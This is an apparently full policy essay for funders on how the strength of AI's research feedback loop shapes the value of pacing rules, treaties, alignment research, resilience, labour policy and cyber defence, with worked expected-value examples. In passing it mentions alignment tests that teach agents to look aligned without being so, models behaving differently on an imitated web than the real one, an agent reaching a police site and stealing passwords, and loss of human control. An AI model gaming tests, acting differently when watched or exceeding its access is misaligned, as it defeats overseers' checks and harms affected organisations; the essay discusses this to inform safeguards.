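| Automated alignment research | Useful but less urgent | Strong only where a machine can check the results | Essential, and hardest to trust |
| Rules that pace AI research | Seldom make a difference | Useful for particular skills | Most valuable |
| Treaties and verification | Easier to negotiate, less urgent | Mostly concern hacking | Most valuable, hardest to negotiate |
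| Misuse defence | Valuable | Most valuable for cybersecurity | Valuable, but defences soon become outdated |
| Societal resilience | Most valuable | Valuable | Helps if already in place |
| Labour policy | Retraining | Help for a few occupations | Income support and shared profits |
| Work on gradual loss of human influence | A leading priority | Needed first inside AI companies | Sudden loss of control is more pressing |

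These are judgements, and the reasons for them matter more than the exact wording in each cell.

### Work that loses value if the loop is weak

If the feedback loop is weak, rules that control the pace of AI research lose the most usefulness. A limit on how much AI may improve in six months would not slow AI that was already improving more slowly than the limit allows. Companies would still have to prove that they were complying, and officials would still have a power they could abuse. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would add little delay if each generation already takes a year.

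If AI progress speeds up in only a few skills, the rules would have to cover those skills individually. Suppose a regulator steps in when the average of ten abilities rises by more than 20% in six months. If hacking ability doubles in that time while the other nine rise by 5% each, the average rises by only 14.5% and the regulator does not step in.

Treaties to slow AI down are also less urgent if the loop is weak. A country that is six months ahead will probably stay about six months ahead, so its rivals have less to fear from waiting and less reason to strike first. If AI progress accelerated broadly, the same lead could become decisive, which would make a treaty far more valuable but also give the leader a strong reason to refuse one. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries start with smaller steps, such as sharing incident reports and running war games that simulate an intelligence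 explosion. Sharing incident reports would be useful however fast AI improves.

Chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to count when verifying an AI treaty, and counting them works best when progress depends on chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 90,000 chips to train today, and a treaty limits every training run to 10,000. If better software cuts the number needed to a third each year, the limit works for two years. If software improves 100-fold in a year, the limit fails in less than six months. A treaty based on chips would therefore be most reliable if the feedback loop is weak, which is also when it is needed least. To prepare for acceleration through software, researchers would have to find ways to verify what the chips are doing.

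A weak feedback loop does less to weaken the case for automated alignment research. AI would take longer to become good at this research, but people would also have longer to do it themselves and to check what AI produces. The worst case is one where AI speeds up mainly the research whose results can be scored automatically. That includes much of the work that makes models more capable, but AI would help less with deciding whether a model's goals are acceptable, because no machine can yet grade the answer. Funders could pay researchers to turn vague questions about alignment into tests that AI agents can work on, though a bad test would teach the agents to look aligned without being aligned.

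In a broad acceleration, AI could do nearly all alignment research, which would then be short of computing power instead of people. Donors who now pay salaries would do better to pay for chips. Where companies have too little incentive to do safety research, Chan and colleagues propose that governments offer tax breaks, prizes, computing power or an advance promise to buy the results.

### Work that gains value if the loop is weak

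The case for work on societal resilience is stronger if the feedback loop is weak, because institutions would have time to learn from the effects of AI. A hospital could introduce an AI system, find out where it fails and change its procedures before the next one arrives. The programme that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out in November works best under these conditions. In a broad acceleration, society would have little time to learn from experience and would have to rely on the protection it already had. Governments might also need to use AI to make decisions faster, and Chan and colleagues want them to work out beforehand how to do this safely.

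A weak loop changes which labour policies are suitable more than it changes how much labour policy matters. With a weak loop, a two-year retraining course can be worthwhile, because the new job will probably last long enough to justify the effort. In a broad acceleration, AI might be able to do the new job before the student graduates, and displaced workers would need an income more than a course. A narrow acceleration would mainly affect people whose work a machine can check, such as some programmers.

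Some writers have proposed windfall clauses for the most extreme case, under which AI companies promise to share any profits above a very high level. Thorstad accepts that if the singularity hypothesis is true, runaway profits are among the most important policy problems, because a few companies could control most of the world economy while human workers could no longer earn enough to live on. If progress is slower or less dramatic, he thinks windfall clauses are still important but less urgent. Signing one early also costs a company little, since it pays only if it makes such profits.

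People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Suppose a welfare office lets AI recommend decisions, then lets it decide simple cases, and after ten years employs nobody who could decide a hard one. Each step saves money and may improve the decisions, but the office can no longer easily take the work back. If thousands of offices, companies and courts do the same, voters and officials may keep their formal powers but have less and less effect on what happens.

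Gradual loss of human influence requires only useful AI and enough time, so a weak feedback loop makes it more likely that gradual loss comes before any sudden one. A weak loop also makes the problem easier to overlook, because no single year looks alarming. If AI progress accelerated instead, the loss could happen first inside AI companies, where researchers might hand over work so quickly that they lose the skill to check it. Few funders treat gradual loss of influence as a main priority, and it deserves more attention if belief in an intelligence explosion falls.

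Misuse defence is useful in all three worlds, but the most useful kind differs. A narrow acceleration would favour attackers in cybersecurity, where an AI agent can try an attack and learn at once whether it worked. Biological weapons would probably advance less quickly, because biology depends more on slow and costly laboratory work. Defenders can use AI too, but Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC warns that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, so organisations already know much of what they need to protect.

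### How likely does acceleration have to be?

A simple calculation shows how the probability of acceleration affects a choice between projects. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. The first prepares for an intelligence explosion, and is worth 10 if progress accelerates and 1 if it doesn't. The second improves hospital cybersecurity and is worth 3 either way. If p is the probability of acceleration, the expected worth of the first project is:

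10 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

This equals 3 when p is 2/9, or about 22%. The funder should choose preparation if acceleration is more likely than that, and cybersecurity if it is less likely.

Published forecasts fall on both sides of the probability at which preparation and cybersecurity are worth the same. In METR's survey, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that the pace of progress would triple, which would make preparation worth 1.7. The experts gave 20%, which would make it worth 2.8, slightly less than cybersecurity. Combining Clark's forecast of full automation with Forethought's rough odds that acceleration would follow gives 30%, which would make preparation worth 3.7, more than cybersecurity. These forecasts concern different events, so they are not strictly comparable, but a funder could justify either project by choosing the forecaster who supports it.

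The values of 10, 1 and 3 are invented, and changing them matters as much as changing the probability.

| Worth of preparation if progress accelerates | Worth if it doesn't | Probability needed to beat cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 22% |
| 30 | 1 | 7% |

The answer also depends on what other donors have funded. If they have already paid for the best preparations, the next project might be worth only half as much, 5 with acceleration and 0.5 without. Acceleration would then have to be at least 56% likely to justify funding the project. A large funder should usually support both kinds of work, because each additional grant of one kind tends to achieve less than the last.

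### When a grant can wait

A funder who is unsure can also keep the money for a year. Thorstad argues for waiting when a threat is distant, because later generations will know more about the technology, have more money to spend on it and, if all goes well, have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to solve first. A funder who waits only a year gains mainly better knowledge.

Suppose the probability of acceleration is 20%, just below the break-even point, and that waiting does not make the cybersecurity project less valuable.

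| What the funder does | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Pays for preparation now | 2.8 |
| Pays for cybersecurity now | 3.0 |
| Waits, then learns for certain which world it is in | 4.4 |
| Waits, then gets evidence that is right 80% of the time | 3.8 |
| Waits for the same evidence, but the delay halves the worth of preparation | 3.0 |

Waiting helps because the funder can then choose preparation only when it seems likely to be useful. With perfect knowledge, the funder gets 10 a fifth of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 4.4. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, a sign of acceleration raises the probability of acceleration only to 50%, but preparation is then worth 5.5, still well above cybersecurity.

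In the last row, the delay halves the value of preparation. Preparation is then worth only 2.75 even after a sign of acceleration, so the funder chooses cybersecurity whether or not that sign appears and gains nothing by waiting. This could easily happen with work that takes years, such as training inspectors or developing medical defences.

Cybersecurity work would also lose value if it were delayed a year while attacks are rising, so the hospital should get its money now. Waiting makes more sense for work that matters only in an intelligence explosion and can be done quickly once people see one coming. For example, a legislature could write an emergency rule in advance and leave it inactive. A funder can also pay a few people to keep slower work going, such as developing verification methods, and expand the team if the evidence gets stronger.

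Anyone who waits should decide beforehand what evidence would change their mind, because even confidential data can be ambiguous, as METR found at Anthropic. Without such a rule, a cautious funder could keep waiting for clearer evidence, and an enthusiastic one could treat every new model as proof.

### What each mistake costs

In the example, funding preparation when progress doesn't accelerate loses 2, because the cybersecurity project would have been worth 3 instead of 1. Funding cybersecurity when progress does accelerate loses 7. The break-even probability of acceleration is therefore 2 ÷ (2 + 7), or about 22%. Someone who thinks the second mistake is 20 times as bad as the first should prepare even if the chance of acceleration is only about 5%.

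If funders overestimate the feedback loop, they spend money preparing for an intelligence explosion instead of protecting people now. Governments may delay useful medicines or give officials emergency powers that are hard to take back. Safety researchers may accept alignment work by AI too readily because they think there is no time to check it. If the predicted explosion doesn't happen, the public may ignore later warnings, including correct ones.

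If funders underestimate the feedback loop, safeguards may come too late. Companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, so outsiders might not notice an acceleration until it was well under way. At worst, people would permanently lose control of AI.

This difference favours some preparation even if the probability is fairly low, especially if the preparation is cheap. But strict limits can also cause irreversible harm, such as when people die while a medicine is delayed.

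Funders could also be right that progress will accelerate and wrong about how. A government that expected a broad acceleration might plan for mass unemployment and superhuman persuasion, but then face a narrow one in which AI agents shut down its power grid. Strong cybersecurity is a good hedge because an attack on the grid is a danger whether progress accelerates broadly, narrowly or not at all.

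### A weak loop can still mean fast progress

Even if the loop is weak, AI could still advance quickly, and the world may not have decades to prepare. Before AI contributed much to research, people took language models from GPT-2's clumsy paragraphs to writing working programs by adding researchers, chips and money.

The same inputs could keep progress fast without any help from AI. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and better software makes each chip three times as useful each year, their combined effect grows about tenfold a year, or nearly 1,000-fold in three years. Even if better software took two years to triple each chip's usefulness, the combined effect would still grow about 190-fold in three years. Companies don't use all their chips for training, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much more computing power could go into a new model.

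The economic loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, could even sustain acceleration without AI doing any research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this would happen if the following product were greater than 1:

(% rise in revenue from 1% more capability) × (% rise in capability from 1% more chips and data)

If 1% more capability brought in 2% more revenue, and 1% more chips and data raised capability by 0.6%, the product of the two figures would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. If the second figure were 0.4%, the product would be 0.8 and the loop would be too weak to accelerate progress on its own. Researchers still have to estimate both figures. The calculation assumes that investment in chips and data rises in step with revenue. This loop would be slower than one that runs through software.

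Progress that depends on money can also slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a shortage of electricity or capital might limit the supply of computing power. Investors might also spend less if they stopped believing that AI could automate research. A funder who concludes that the loop is weak should therefore track chips and investment more closely and give less weight to how much code AI writes. The funder could reasonably move some money from pacing rules to resilience, but should not assume that dangerous abilities are far away.

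### Measures worth having in all three worlds

Governments could start by requiring AI companies to report on the automation of their research. If the loop is weak, the reports would show that costly preparations can wait. If the acceleration is narrow, they would show which skills to worry about, and if it is broad, they could give the earliest official warning. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. They also want companies to report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, and who oversees those systems when the stakes are high. Only companies near the frontier would need to report, and their reports could be confidential.

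Companies should also have to report incidents quickly. Two months is a long time for detectives to have a false murder tip without knowing its source, and an outside organisation would need to know much sooner if an AI agent had stolen its passwords. A fixed deadline is already worth having, and would matter more if AI improved quickly.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies run some tests of automated researchers on networks with no connection to the outside world. They have an intelligence explosion in mind, but the same precaution would have kept Haiku away from the police site. However, a model may behave differently on an imitation of the web than on the real one, so companies would still need some carefully supervised tests online.

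Ordinary cybersecurity is also worth paying for, whether the feedback loop is weak or strong. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Much of the work consists of dull tasks, such as finding forgotten access keys and unprotected connections, which AI agents can now discover in minutes.

Institutions that hand work over to AI could also keep enough trained people to take it back. This would limit the gradual loss of human influence if the feedback loop is weak, and would ensure that someone can still question the AI's work if progress accelerates. Keeping these people costs money every year, and they lose their skills without practice. A welfare office, for example, could have staff decide a random sample of cases without AI each month, then compare their decisions with the system's.
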